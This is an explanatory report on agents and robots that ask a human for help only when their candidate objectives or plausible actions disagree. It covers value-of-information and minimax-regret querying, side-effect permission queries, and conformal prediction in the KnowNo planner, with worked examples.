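# Asking for help only when candidate objectives disagree about the next action

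## What it means to ask only when the candidates disagree

An agent, meaning a robot or program that chooses actions, often has to follow an instruction that fits more than one plan. In one family of designs, the agent keeps all the plausible readings, works out the next step under each, and asks a person only when those steps differ. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person telling a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. The instruction fits both bowls, and heating the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire, so the robot should ask which bowl the person means. If only the plastic bowl is on the counter, the robot should proceed without asking.

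Papers in this area use different names for the same parts, so this report uses the terms below. An *objective* is a rule that scores outcomes, often called a reward function. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. The *candidate set* contains whatever the agent still treats as plausible, which may be objectives, models of the world, models of how a person would act, or possible next actions. The *mentor* answers the agent's question or chooses for it, and is usually a person but can be a trusted policy. A *query* is one request to the mentor at the moment of decision, and the *query rate* is the share of steps at which the agent makes one. An *unassisted action* is one the agent takes without asking.

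Asking for help matters most when experimenting is dangerous. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments that look alike at the start. In one, action *a* earns a reward of 1 at every step, and action *b* leads to a state that gives no reward forever. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Whichever action the agent tries first will trap it in the zero-reward state in one of the environments, so it can't safely learn by experimenting. Someone who already knows the environment can identify the safe action with one answer. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) starts from the same problem and also requires the agent to become self-sufficient, with its query rate going to zero over time.

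### Different goals, same next step

Suppose the robot cannot tell whether the person wants a hot lunch now or wants frozen soup to thaw gently for the evening. The two objectives call for different power settings and times, and choosing the wrong ones could spoil the meal. But under either objective, the robot first has to open the microwave door, put the plastic bowl inside, and close the door. If it compares only next actions, it does all of this without help and asks when it reaches the control panel. If it compared whole objectives instead, it would ask before starting, and it would also ask about differences that never affect what it does.

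Two objectives can also be nearly identical and still disagree about the next action. Suppose two plastic bowls are on the counter, and the candidates differ only over which one the person wants heated. The robot then has to ask before it moves its arm. The overall difference between objectives is therefore a poor guide to whether the robot should ask.

The contents of the set matter just as much. In the original example, if every candidate objective counted a fire as bad, the robot would have no need to ask, because the plastic bowl is the better choice under each of them. The robot that Ren and colleagues built instead uses a list of possible actions scored by a language model, and it asks if the scores leave both bowls on the list.

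Even when the candidates agree on the next step, the question can still be useful later. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what the agent has permission to do, or the value of later actions. Learning whether the person wants lunch or thawed soup does not meet this condition, because it changes which power setting is best. The robot loses nothing by waiting to ask until the door is closed, provided the person is still in the kitchen by then. If the person is about to leave, it is better to ask early, but a rule based only on the next action does not account for this.

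### Why the unassisted actions are right

The case for these schemes rests on a short argument. Write *H* for the candidate set, *h\** for the truth, and *h*(*x*) for the action that candidate *h* gives in situation *x*. The argument has three premises:

1. The truth is in the set: *h\** belongs to *H*.
2. The agent acts alone in situation *x* only if *h*(*x*) is the same action for every *h* in *H*.
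3. When the agent asks in situation *x*, the mentor's answer is *h\**(*x*).

If the agent acts without asking, every candidate gives the same action. One of the candidates is correct, so that action is right. This doesn't depend on probabilities or on how good the candidates are on average. With ninety-nine bad candidates and one correct one, the agent may ask a great many questions, but it won't take a wrong action unassisted.

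An accurate mentor makes the assisted steps right and also helps keep the later unassisted ones right, because the agent uses each answer to rule out candidate objectives. A correct answer never rules out the true objective, but a single wrong answer can. The remaining candidates may then all agree on a wrong action, and the agent will take it without asking.

Of the three premises, a designer can guarantee only the rule for when to act alone, because it depends on how the program works. The other two are claims about the world. Learning theorists call the assumption that the truth is among the possibilities *realizability*. Ren and colleagues' proof has the same structure as the argument above. It shows that, given accurate human help, their robot fails only when the right action is missing from its set. They use a statistical method called conformal prediction to ensure that the set contains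 the right action with a probability the user chooses, rather than assuming that it always does.

The standard for a "right" action also depends on what the candidates are. If they are objectives, a right action is one that serves the person's true objective. If they are models of the mentor, it is whatever the mentor would have done, good or bad. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor whose policy is suboptimal, and they measure their agent against that mentor.

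### The simplest algorithm and its question count

For a finite candidate set and a mentor who always gives the same answer in the same situation, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out a procedure that takes only a few lines. They write about predicting outputs, but predicting the right action is a case of that. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It computes the action that each remaining candidate gives in the present situation.
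2. If they all give the same action, it takes that action.
3. If they give more than one, it queries the mentor and takes the action in the answer.
4. After a query, it deletes every candidate that gave a different action.

The agent queries the mentor only when its candidate objectives lead to at least two different actions. The mentor's answer can match only one of those actions, so each query eliminates at least one candidate. Because the true objective is never eliminated, a set of *N* candidates can shrink at most *N* − 1 times before only one is left. At that point no disagreement remains and the agent stops asking. It therefore asks at most *N* − 1 questions, however long it runs.

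Suppose a kitchen robot looks after eight dishes, exactly one of which must never go in the microwave. It has eight candidates. Candidate 1 is the rule "heat anything but dish 1", candidate 2 is "heat anything but dish 2", and so on. The forbidden dish is number 8, and people bring the dishes in order. At dish 1, candidate 1 gives "refuse" and the other seven give "heat", so the robot asks. The mentor tells it to heat the dish, which rules out only candidate 1. Each of dishes 2 to 7 likewise leads to a query that rules out one candidate. After seven queries only candidate 8 remains, and the robot refuses dish 8 without asking.

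Three queries would be enough if people brought loaded trays instead. A tray with dishes 1 to 4 splits the candidates four against four. The mentor approves it, which leaves candidates 5 to 8. A tray with dishes 5 and 6 halves those, and dish 7 on its own settles the last pair. But the robot does not control what is on the trays, so it would need luck to finish in three queries. Li and colleagues assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks both which candidate is correct and the order in which situations arrive, and the limit of *N* − 1 still holds.

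Because the limit does not grow with time, the query rate must fall. Eight candidates allow at most seven queries in a thousand steps, a rate of 0.7%. The limit does not determine when the queries come. Two candidates may give the same action in every ordinary situation and differ in one that arises only after years without a query, and the agent will then ask about it. If that situation never arises, the agent never learns which candidate was true, but it doesn't need to because both give the same action in every situation it meets.

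A well-chosen candidate set lets a learner ask far less often. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron always starts a fight unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is also there. The learner has to predict whether a given group will fight. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that only memorizes answers may have to ask about each one. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so a learner that uses those as its candidates asks at most 89 times.

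However, a learner that must never be wrong may have to ask a very large number of questions. Li and colleagues give an example in which the unknown rule is a conjunction, so an action is allowed only if certain features out of *n* are all present. A learner that may guess can answer "not allowed" whenever it is unsure, and it will make at most *n* + 1 mistakes. A learner that must ask instead of guessing may need a number of queries that grows like 2 to the power *n*/2. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions, so guessing is the better choice when mistakes do little harm.

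The assumption that the mentor is consistent also matters. If the mentor picks the blue bowl on some days and the white one on others, a single answer no longer rules out a candidate, and the agent has to estimate how often the mentor picks each. For one yes-or-no choice in one situation, Li and colleagues' formula gives (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) queries, where ε is the error the agent can tolerate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Even an error of 0.1 with a 5% chance of exceeding it requires 185 queries.

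### Where the idea comes from

The rule of asking where the surviving candidates differ is older than its use for safety. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) used it to save labelling effort, under the name selective sampling. (A conference version, *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, came out in 1990.) The learner looks at unlabelled examples and requests a label only inside a "region of uncertainty", where two rules that both fit the data so far would classify an example differently. A label outside the region would teach it nothing. Unlike the kitchen robot, this learner has some choice over what to ask about. To find a boundary point on a line to within an error of ε, it can repeatedly halve the interval, which takes on the order of ln(1/ε) queries, while random examples would take on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/ε).

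Cohn and colleagues also identified an easy mistake that later designers still have to avoid, which is to train a single neural network and ask wherever its output is neither close to 0 nor close to 1. This measures only one candidate's uncertainty, and training tends to make a network confident even in regions where it has seen no data. In one of their tests, the true rule covered two separate areas, the first random examples missed one of them, and ten rounds of querying never went near it. They instead approximated the two extremes of the candidate set, the most general and most specific rules that fit the data, and asked where those two differed.

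In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the phrase "ask for help" goes back to Clouse's 1996 dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, which later papers usually date to 1997. García and Fernández describe the method in their 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning. The agent either spreads its requests evenly over training or asks when it is unsure, meaning that its estimates of the long-run value of the best and worst actions are close together. In a maze, the second rule makes the agent ask for help when a mistake would matter little, because a wrong turn adds only a few steps and the true values of neighbouring moves are therefore close. This rule also depends on one set of estimates, not on disagreement between candidates.

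Li and colleagues then made "no mistakes, and a limited number of questions" into a formal standard for learning algorithms. Their motivating example is a traveller choosing among three routes with unknown costs. After taking the middle route, which costs 13, the traveller fits a formula to the data, estimates that the top route costs 14, and so takes the middle one forever. The top route in fact costs 12. An algorithm that tracks which costs the data determine would mark part of the top route as unknown, explore it, and switch to that route.

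### How the schemes differ

Later work changes the simple algorithm in three places. The first is the kind of candidate, which can be an objective, or a next action as in the microwave example. Each of Kosoy's candidates pairs a model of the environment with a model of the mentor. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about agents that learn by imitation, the candidates are models that assign probabilities to what a demonstrator would do.

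Schemes also differ in how much disagreement triggers a query. In the simple algorithm, one dissenting candidate is enough. Kosoy's looser test lets the agent take an action if, under every surviving candidate, the mentor would have some chance of taking it. This is safe in Kosoy's setting because the mentor never takes a ruinous action. Other schemes weigh penalties. In *CATWAY* (2026), a robot loses 5 points for acting on an ambiguous instruction and 1 point for asking about a clear one. If every instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot acts without asking when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 5/6. It then accepts a known risk of error, which the three-premise argument does not allow.

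The last difference is how schemes keep the true candidate in the set. Many assume that it starts there. Keeping every candidate forever is safe but lets one far-fetched candidate keep triggering questions, so Kosoy's agent drops any candidate whose probability falls below a threshold η. With *N* candidates, the chance of dropping the true one is then at most η(*N* − 1), or 0.7% for eight candidates and a threshold of one in a thousand. Robot planners that use conformal prediction instead set their threshold from the scores on past tasks for which a person has marked the right action.

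## Candidate reward functions: when an answer could change the action

A reward function scores every available action, so an agent whose candidates are reward functions can detect a disagreement and measure how much it matters. Suppose an office robot clearing a desk finds a stack of old papers that it can shred or file. Under objective 1, which the robot gives a probability of 0.6, the person mainly wants less clutter, so shredding scores 10 and filing scores 8. Under objective 2, with a probability of 0.4, the person needs the records, so shredding scores −100 and filing scores 9. The best action differs between the two objectives, so a robot that follows the simplest rule has to ask.

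### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after an answer instead of before it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea from 1960s decision theory to language-model agents. Write *b*(*h*) for the probability of objective *h*, and *U*(*h*, *a*) for the score of action *a* under it. The calculation then has three steps:

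1. The value of acting now is *V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(*h*) *U*(*h*, *a*), the best expected score without a question.
2. For each possible answer *y*, the agent works out its revised probabilities *b*ᵧ and the value *V*(*b*ᵧ) of the best action under them.
3. The value of the question is the average of *V*(*b*ᵧ) over the possible answers, minus *V*(*b*). The agent asks if this exceeds the cost of asking.

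In the office, filing has an expected score of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4 and shredding has an expected score of −34, so a robot that doesn't ask will file. A robot that asks and gets a true answer will shred under objective 1 and file under objective 2. Its expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, so the answer raises the expected score by 1.2.

If the score for shredding under objective 1 drops from 10 to 6, filing becomes the best action under both objectives. The robot will then file regardless of the answer, so asking the question has no value. The same holds whenever all the candidate objectives share a best action. That action stays best however the probabilities shift, and its expected score, averaged over the possible answers, equals its current expected score.

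If no single action is best under every candidate, an answer that reveals the true objective always has positive value. So if asking carries no penalty and answers are complete and truthful, a robot using the value-of-information rule asks in the same situations as one using strict disagreement. The two rules diverge once asking lowers the robot's score. The table adds a third rule, maximin, under which the robot picks the action whose worst score is highest. Filing scores at least 8 and shredding can score −100, so a maximin robot files without asking. It gives up at most 2 points, which happens if objective 1 is true.

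| Rule | A question costs 0.5 | A question costs 3 | Shredding lowered to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict disagreement | Asks, expects 9.1 | Asks, expects 6.6 | Files, expects 8.4 |
| Value of information | Asks, expects 9.1 | Files, expects 8.4 | Files, expects 8.4 |
| Maximin | Files, expects 8.4 | Files, expects 8.4 | Files, expects 8.4 |

The value-of-information rule does best on average here, but it allows gambles that the other two rules forbid. With the original scores and the probability of objective 1 raised to 0.99, shredding has an expected score of 8.9, filing has 8.01, and an answer is worth 1.09. If asking lowers the score by 1.2, the robot shreds the papers without asking and accepts a 1% chance of destroying records that the person needs. No probability makes an answer in this example worth more than about 1.96, even though the worst mistake loses 109 points, because filing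 is such a good fallback.

Even when the candidates disagree about the next action, an answer can also be too unreliable to be worth asking for. The robot should shred only if the probability of objective 1 is above about 0.982. If the person answers correctly 90% of the time, the reply "shred them" raises that probability from 0.6 to only 0.93. The robot would file after either reply, so it has no reason to ask. With these scores, the question has value only if the person is right more than 97% of the time.

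### Regret over a range of reward functions

The calculation above needs a probability for each objective, and a designer may have no good way to choose one. Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented at a 2009 conference) does not require these probabilities. A Markov decision process is a standard model in which each action moves the agent from one state to another with some probability and earns a reward. The agent in the paper knows the transition probabilities but has only a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each state-action pair. Every reward function within the bounds is a candidate, so there are infinitely many candidates.

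They choose a policy by *minimax regret*. A policy's regret under one reward function is how far it falls short of the best policy for that function, and its maximum regret is the largest shortfall under any candidate. The agent picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, δ, so no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever candidate is true. When δ reaches zero, the chosen policy is optimal under every remaining candidate. In the simple algorithm, the agent acts alone under the same condition, applied to single actions instead of whole policies.

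In the office, filing has a maximum regret of 2 and shredding has one of 109, so minimax regret and maximin both lead to filing. The two rules would differ if shredding scored 10 under objective 1 and −1 under objective 2, while filing scored 1 and 0. Maximin would then lead to filing, because its worst score is 0 rather than −1, but the robot would lose 9 points if objective 1 were correct. Minimax regret would lead to shredding, which is never more than 1 point short of the best action.

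A program can find the minimax-regret policy by alternating between two problems. It first finds the policy whose maximum regret is smallest over a short list of pairs, each made up of a reward function and a rival policy. It then searches the whole candidate set for the pair that gives this policy the most regret, and adds that pair to the list. It repeats these steps until the search finds no pair with higher regret than those already on the list. The current policy is then the minimax-regret policy.

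The same calculation helps the agent choose its questions. Each question has the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least *b*?", with *b* halfway between the current bounds, so that either answer halves the range. Regan and Boutilier multiply the range for each state-action pair by how often the chosen policy or its worst-case rival visits that pair, and ask about the pair with the largest product rather than the one with the widest range. They weight by visits because learning the reward for a pair that neither policy visits can't reduce the regret.

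Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards. The agent reached zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8% of its initial uncertainty remaining, measured as the total width of the reward ranges. Asking about the widest range first cut the uncertainty to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger test with 900 state-action pairs, the agent divided computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs. When they chose questions with a maximin policy instead of the minimax-regret policy, the questions covered 68%.

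These savings depend on the task staying the same. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies such methods to allocating donor hearts, notes that a low regret bound for one set of available policies doesn't generally carry over to another, because the agent hasn't accurately learned what the person values. If the office gets a scanner, the robot may have to ask about papers again. The minimax-regret approach also gives no advance limit on the number of questions needed to reach a given bound, unlike the *N* − 1 limit for a finite candidate set. Regan and Boutilier also assume that every answer is correct.

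### Asking permission for side effects

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses regret for a narrower kind of uncertainty. The agent knows its goal but not all the features of its surroundings it may change on the way. It knows that some are permitted and some are forbidden, and it treats the unknown ones as forbidden until a person gives permission. Each way of dividing the unknown features into permitted and forbidden is in effect one candidate objective, so ten unknown features give 1,024 candidates.

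Their main example is a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet. The next two go around the carpet through an open door, and both require the robot to move a box and open a second door. A slower fourth route avoids the boxes but still requires opening the second door. The room also contains a third box and a third door.

The robot first works out which features could matter:

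1. It plans as if it may change everything. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list of relevant features.
2. It plans again with the carpet forbidden. The best route now moves the first box and opens the second door, so both go on the list.
3. It continues with different combinations of listed features forbidden, and adds whatever the new plans would change.
4. It stops when it has covered every combination and the list has stopped growing.

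The list omits the third box and the third door because no best plan changes them under any set of permissions. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every plan that could be best. It can skip any combination for which it has already found a best plan, which removes 11 of the 16 combinations in the example.

The robot may then ask one question about at most *k* features. For each possible question, it calculates the maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by not asking a different question, across all possible sets of true permissions. It picks the question with the smallest maximum regret. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets on a six-by-six grid, the algorithm always found a best question by this measure, and it was much faster than checking every combination. A simpler method that adds features greedily often did as well when *k* was small. The algorithm's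 advantage over the greedy method was largest with ten relevant features and four allowed in the question, and it disappeared when the robot could ask about nearly all the features.

This scheme is safe even if the robot asks a poor question. If it asks about the wrong carpet, it learns little and takes a slower route, but it still leaves alone everything it has no permission to change. The slow route is its fallback, as filing is in the office example. Without a fallback, the robot has to find a permitted plan before it can do anything, and in the worst case it has to ask about every unknown feature. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses that situation with an algorithm that tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Neither method protects a feature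 that the designer left off the list.

### Assistants that plan their own questions

The agents of Regan and Boutilier and of Zhang and colleagues ask first and act afterwards, whereas an *assistance game* does not separate the two. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe it as a two-player game in which a user and an assistant share a goal that the assistant cannot observe. Shah and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that it is better to combine learning the goal and acting on it in one policy than to learn a reward function separately. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites them for the consequence that the assistant can reduce its uncertainty where it matters for its decisions.

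An assistant that maximizes the person's reward minus a penalty for each question should ask only when the answer could change its action. If the cupboard contains only gray folders, asking whether the person prefers blue ones would incur the penalty without changing what the assistant does, so its best policy never includes that question. A program that tries to learn the whole reward function would still have a reason to ask.

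That policy is hard to find. Laidlaw and colleagues note that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, partly because larger ones involve intractable decision problems. People's goals may also change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a finite set of candidate preferences in which the true one can differ from round to round. An agent that permanently deletes candidates would fail in this setting, because a correct answer in one round could rule out the true preference in a later round.

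Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, avoid the full planning problem by valuing one question at a time. They first train a robot on many tasks with different reward functions, so that for each one it can estimate the long-run value of any action. While the robot is running, it keeps a probability for each task and does the following at every step:

1. It considers pairs of actions that it could ask the person to choose between.
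2. For each pair, it predicts how likely each reply is. The person is more likely to choose the better action, and the larger the difference in value, the more reliable the choice.
3. It updates its task probabilities for each possible reply and finds the action with the highest average value under them.
4. It calculates how much the question would raise the expected value of its action. If the best question exceeds a threshold *c*, it asks; otherwise it acts.

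In the third step, the robot has to average over tasks first and then choose the best action. If it chose the best action for each task and then averaged, it would be assuming that it already knew the task, and every question would have a value of exactly zero. The formula in the paper has this reversed order, although the accompanying text describes the correct one.

Twenty-two people tried the method in a driving simulator, where the car might ask whether to slow down or change lanes to overtake. The car asked 8.24 questions on average. With a rule that had it ask whenever it was very uncertain about an action's value, it asked an average of 10.33, and 8.51 of those repeated the question from the step before. Among people who cared most about speed, the average speed differed from the preferred one by 7.9% with the new method and 14.7% with the uncertainty rule. Participants rated the new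 method clearly higher for asking at important moments. Their other ratings also favored it, but those differences were not statistically significant.

### When one answer serves many decisions

In the office example, an answer is worth 1.2 for one stack of papers. If three similar stacks are coming and the same objective applies to all of them, the answer is worth 3.6, so asking is worthwhile even with a penalty of 3. A robot that considers only the current stack would not ask about any of them.

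*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies this problem in a simple model. At each step, the agent either tries one of several options, whose outcomes it has to learn, or takes a penalty of 1 to ask about the person's preference regarding one of them. It never sees its reward, which depends on both the outcome and the preference. Jeon and Van Roy measure regret against always choosing the best option.

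Thompson sampling, a standard method that takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, fails here because a question always carries a penalty of 1 and is never the best immediate action. The agent therefore never asks, learns nothing about preferences, and keeps choosing options at random. Gathering information for a fixed period and then acting on it also fails in the long run, because there is always some chance that the agent settled on the wrong option and will never find out. In both cases, regret grows in proportion to time.

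Information-directed sampling instead picks the action, or the random mix of actions, that minimizes the squared expected regret divided by the information gained. It can choose to ask a question even though asking adds to regret, but questions become less attractive as there is less left to learn. Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret under this method grows no faster than about *T* to the power 3/4 over *T* steps. Each question adds at least 1 to the regret, so the same limit applies to the number of questions, and the query rate goes to zero. The bound has large constants, so with 16 options it isn't useful until after more than a billion steps. In their simulations with 16 options, regret grew much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

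Pure information-gain methods choose the question expected to yield the most information about unknown outcomes and preferences, whether or not that information affects a choice. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses such a method to direct questions toward features of the reward that earlier evidence left unclear. This makes sense when the aim is to learn a reward function for later use, but an agent with one task to finish may ask questions whose answers it doesn't need.

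### Language-model assistants since 2025

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly. Its program, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several interpretations of a request, weigh them, suggest clarifying questions and simulate the user's replies. It asks a question only if the expected result of asking, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting now. A second version differed only in valuing questions by information gain. On ambiguous factual questions, this version and a third, which asked until its uncertainty was low, gave answers similar in quality to REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

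REVOIR also accounts for the chance that the user will correct a wrong answer. If a correction takes little effort, acting can be the easiest way to find out what the user meant. REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers. This doesn't help with shredding, because a correction would come too late.

On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Part of REVOIR's lead came from examples of other users' preferences in its prompt. Without them, it satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. The users in all these tests were also simulated.

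Dong and colleagues' results show how much the method depends on good probabilities. Their agent matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping. They then varied the penalty for asking a question in the guessing and diagnosis tasks. At a penalty of 0.05, the agent scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10, it scored 0.90 less than the best alternative, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model most likely overestimated what it would learn. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities less reliable for diagnosis, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much as in the guessing game.

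Researchers cannot easily tell from a final score whether an agent asked the right questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of tasks that a solver can optimize exactly. The solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best decision, so researchers can compare the agent's questions with the facts that mattered.

### Near ties and equally good actions

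Suppose the robot can file papers by name or by date. One objective scores these at 9.00 and 8.99, and the other reverses the scores. If the robot must ask whenever the objectives disagree, it has to ask here, although the answer improves the expected score by only 0.005 if both objectives are equally likely. A simple remedy is to let the robot act alone if some action is within a tolerance ε of the best one under every candidate objective. It then loses at most ε per decision, as long as the scores include long-run consequences. With a tolerance of 0.01, these losses could add up to 10 points over a thousand decisions.

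Answers are also least reliable when two actions are nearly tied. Under the response model and setting for human accuracy that Myers and colleagues use, a person choosing between actions 0.01 apart picks the better one only 52.5% of the time. A robot that deleted every candidate that disagreed with the reply would discard the true objective almost half the time, for a negligible gain.

Exact ties can make the program detect a disagreement that doesn't exist. For example, two shelves may be equally good under both objectives, but the program picks the left one for objective 1 and the right one for objective 2. The robot should therefore compare the full sets of best actions and act alone if some action belongs to all of them. It isn't enough for each pair of candidates to share a best action. If three candidates have the best actions {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, every pair overlaps, but no action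 is best under all three.

The program must also account for ties when it deletes candidates. Suppose the true objective ranks both shelves equally, but the program recorded only "right shelf" for it. If the mentor says "left shelf", the program would wrongly delete the true objective. It should delete a candidate only when the mentor's choice is not among that candidate's best actions.

### Agreement now, disagreement later

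A step that scores well today under every candidate can rule out a step that would score higher tomorrow under one of them. Suppose throwing away an empty carton scores 1 under both objectives, but objective 2 also gives 20 for returning a faulty printer the next day, which the person can't do without the carton. A robot that compares only today's scores throws the carton away without asking. If it compares complete plans, it asks, because the best plan under objective 2 keeps the carton.

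Comparing the first step of each candidate's best plan works here but not in every case. Suppose the robot has two boxes, one to destroy and one to archive, and thinks each box is equally likely to be the one to destroy. Taking them to the basement scores 10 if the robot handles them correctly and −100 if it mixes them up. Leaving both in the office scores 8. Under either objective, the best plan starts by taking the boxes downstairs, so the candidates agree on the first step. But if the robot can't contact anyone from the basement or bring the boxes back, it will have to guess, with an expected score of −45.

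The error is that each candidate's best plan is chosen as if the robot will know which candidate is true by the time the plans diverge. The robot should compare plans it can carry out with the knowledge it will have. Without an answer, it can go down and destroy the first box, go down and destroy the second, or leave both in the office. No plan is best under both objectives, and leaving the boxes has the highest expected score, at 8. Asking before going down raises the expected score to 10, so the answer is worth 2.

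These plans also have to include the option of asking later, or the robot will ask too early. If there is a phone in the basement, "go down, then ask" gets a reward of 10 minus the penalty for asking under either objective, so the robot can set off without asking first. Similarly, a kitchen robot can open the microwave door before it knows which power setting to use.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes this error. It uses long-run values calculated as if the robot will act optimally for the true task from the next step on, which is too optimistic if the best policies later diverge. The method also ignores the value of future questions, and they suggest that this may compensate, because the robot will probably ask when it reaches the point of disagreement. This requires that the robot can still ask at that point, as it can in the basement with a phone but not in the one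 without.

Another reason regret has to cover whole plans is that the true objective doesn't change from step to step. Suppose a plan loses 2 points on Monday if objective 1 is true and 2 points on Tuesday if objective 2 is true. Adding each day's worst case gives a loss of 4, but only one objective can be true, so the plan never loses more than 2. Regan and Boutilier note that solving their own problem one step at a time would let an imaginary opponent change the reward function between steps. They instead require one reward function to hold throughout, which makes the exact calculation feasible only for small problems. REVOIR keeps its calculation manageable by looking only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list as one of its limitations.

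## Robot planners that ask when more than one action remains plausible

Unlike the agents in the previous section, a household robot that takes instructions in ordinary language usually starts with neither a list of possible objectives nor bounds on the rewards. A language model can suggest its next step, but the robot needs a rule for deciding which suggestions to consider. Ren and colleagues, who gave the example of the two bowls and the microwave, were the first to use conformal prediction for this. Later conformal planners for robots build on the design of their planner, KnowNo.

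### From an instruction to a set of options

KnowNo makes each decision in five steps:

1. A program describes the scene and the person's instruction in text, adds examples from other scenes, and prompts a language model for four different next steps, A to D.
2. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five options.
3. It prompts the model to name the correct option with a single letter, and reads off the probability that the model gives each letter.
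4. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. These options form the prediction set.
5. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, the robot asks a person to choose among them, and the person stops the robot if none of them is right.

The multiple-choice format avoids two problems with scoring whole sentences. A sentence's score is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each below 1, so longer descriptions of an action tend to score lower. The model also divides its probability among different wordings of the same action. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences, the robot asked about every task in one group of tests, compared with 79% when they scored letters.

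Option E ensures that the list always contains a right answer, because E is correct whenever the model's four suggestions, A to D, are all wrong. Without E, no threshold could put a right answer into the set in those cases. If E is in the set and the person chooses it, they tell the robot what to do instead. A robot left with only E also has to ask, because E doesn't name an action.

### Setting the threshold

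Language models are often confident and wrong. If a designer wants the robot to succeed 85% of the time and adds options from the most probable down until the model's probabilities total 85%, the resulting sets may contain the right option much less often than that. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, uses the model's performance on tasks with known answers, so it doesn't rely on the probabilities being accurate.

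The designer first collects *N* calibration cases, each with the correct option marked, and chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The cut-off *q* is the calibration score with rank (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number, counting from the smallest score. On a new task, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

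With 19 cases and ε = 0.15, the rank is 20 × 0.85 = 17. Suppose the 17th smallest score is 0.8, so the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.2 in that case. The robot then keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal one, both stay and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.75 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl stays and the robot acts.

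The number of cases limits how high a target the designer can usefully set. With 19 cases and a target of 96%, the rank is 19.2, which rounds up to 20. There are only 19 scores, so the cut-off is infinite, and the robot keeps all five options and asks every time. With a target of 99%, the robot needs at least 99 cases before it can ever act alone.

### Why the set usually contains the right option

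The proof compares *s*, the score of the right option on the new task, with the 19 calibration scores. For simplicity, we assume that no two scores are equal.

1. The program keeps the right option exactly when *s* is no larger than the cut-off, which is the 17th smallest calibration score.
2. That happens exactly when *s* ranks 17th or lower among all 20 scores, counting from the smallest.
3. If the new task comes from the same source as the calibration cases, nothing marks it out from them, so *s* is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks.
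4. The probability that *s* has one of the lowest 17 ranks is therefore 17/20, or 85%.

Statisticians call the condition in the third step *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 20 cases is equally likely. The same argument shows that coverage is at least 1 − ε for any *N* and ε. Without ties, coverage is also at most 1 − ε + 1/(*N* + 1), so the sets aren't much more cautious than the designer requested.

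The formula includes the extra 1 because the new task also takes a place in the ranking. With 20 calibration cases, the 17th smallest score covers 85% of those cases, but it covers a new task with a probability of only 17/21, or 81%. The formula selects the 18th smallest score instead, which raises that probability to 86%.

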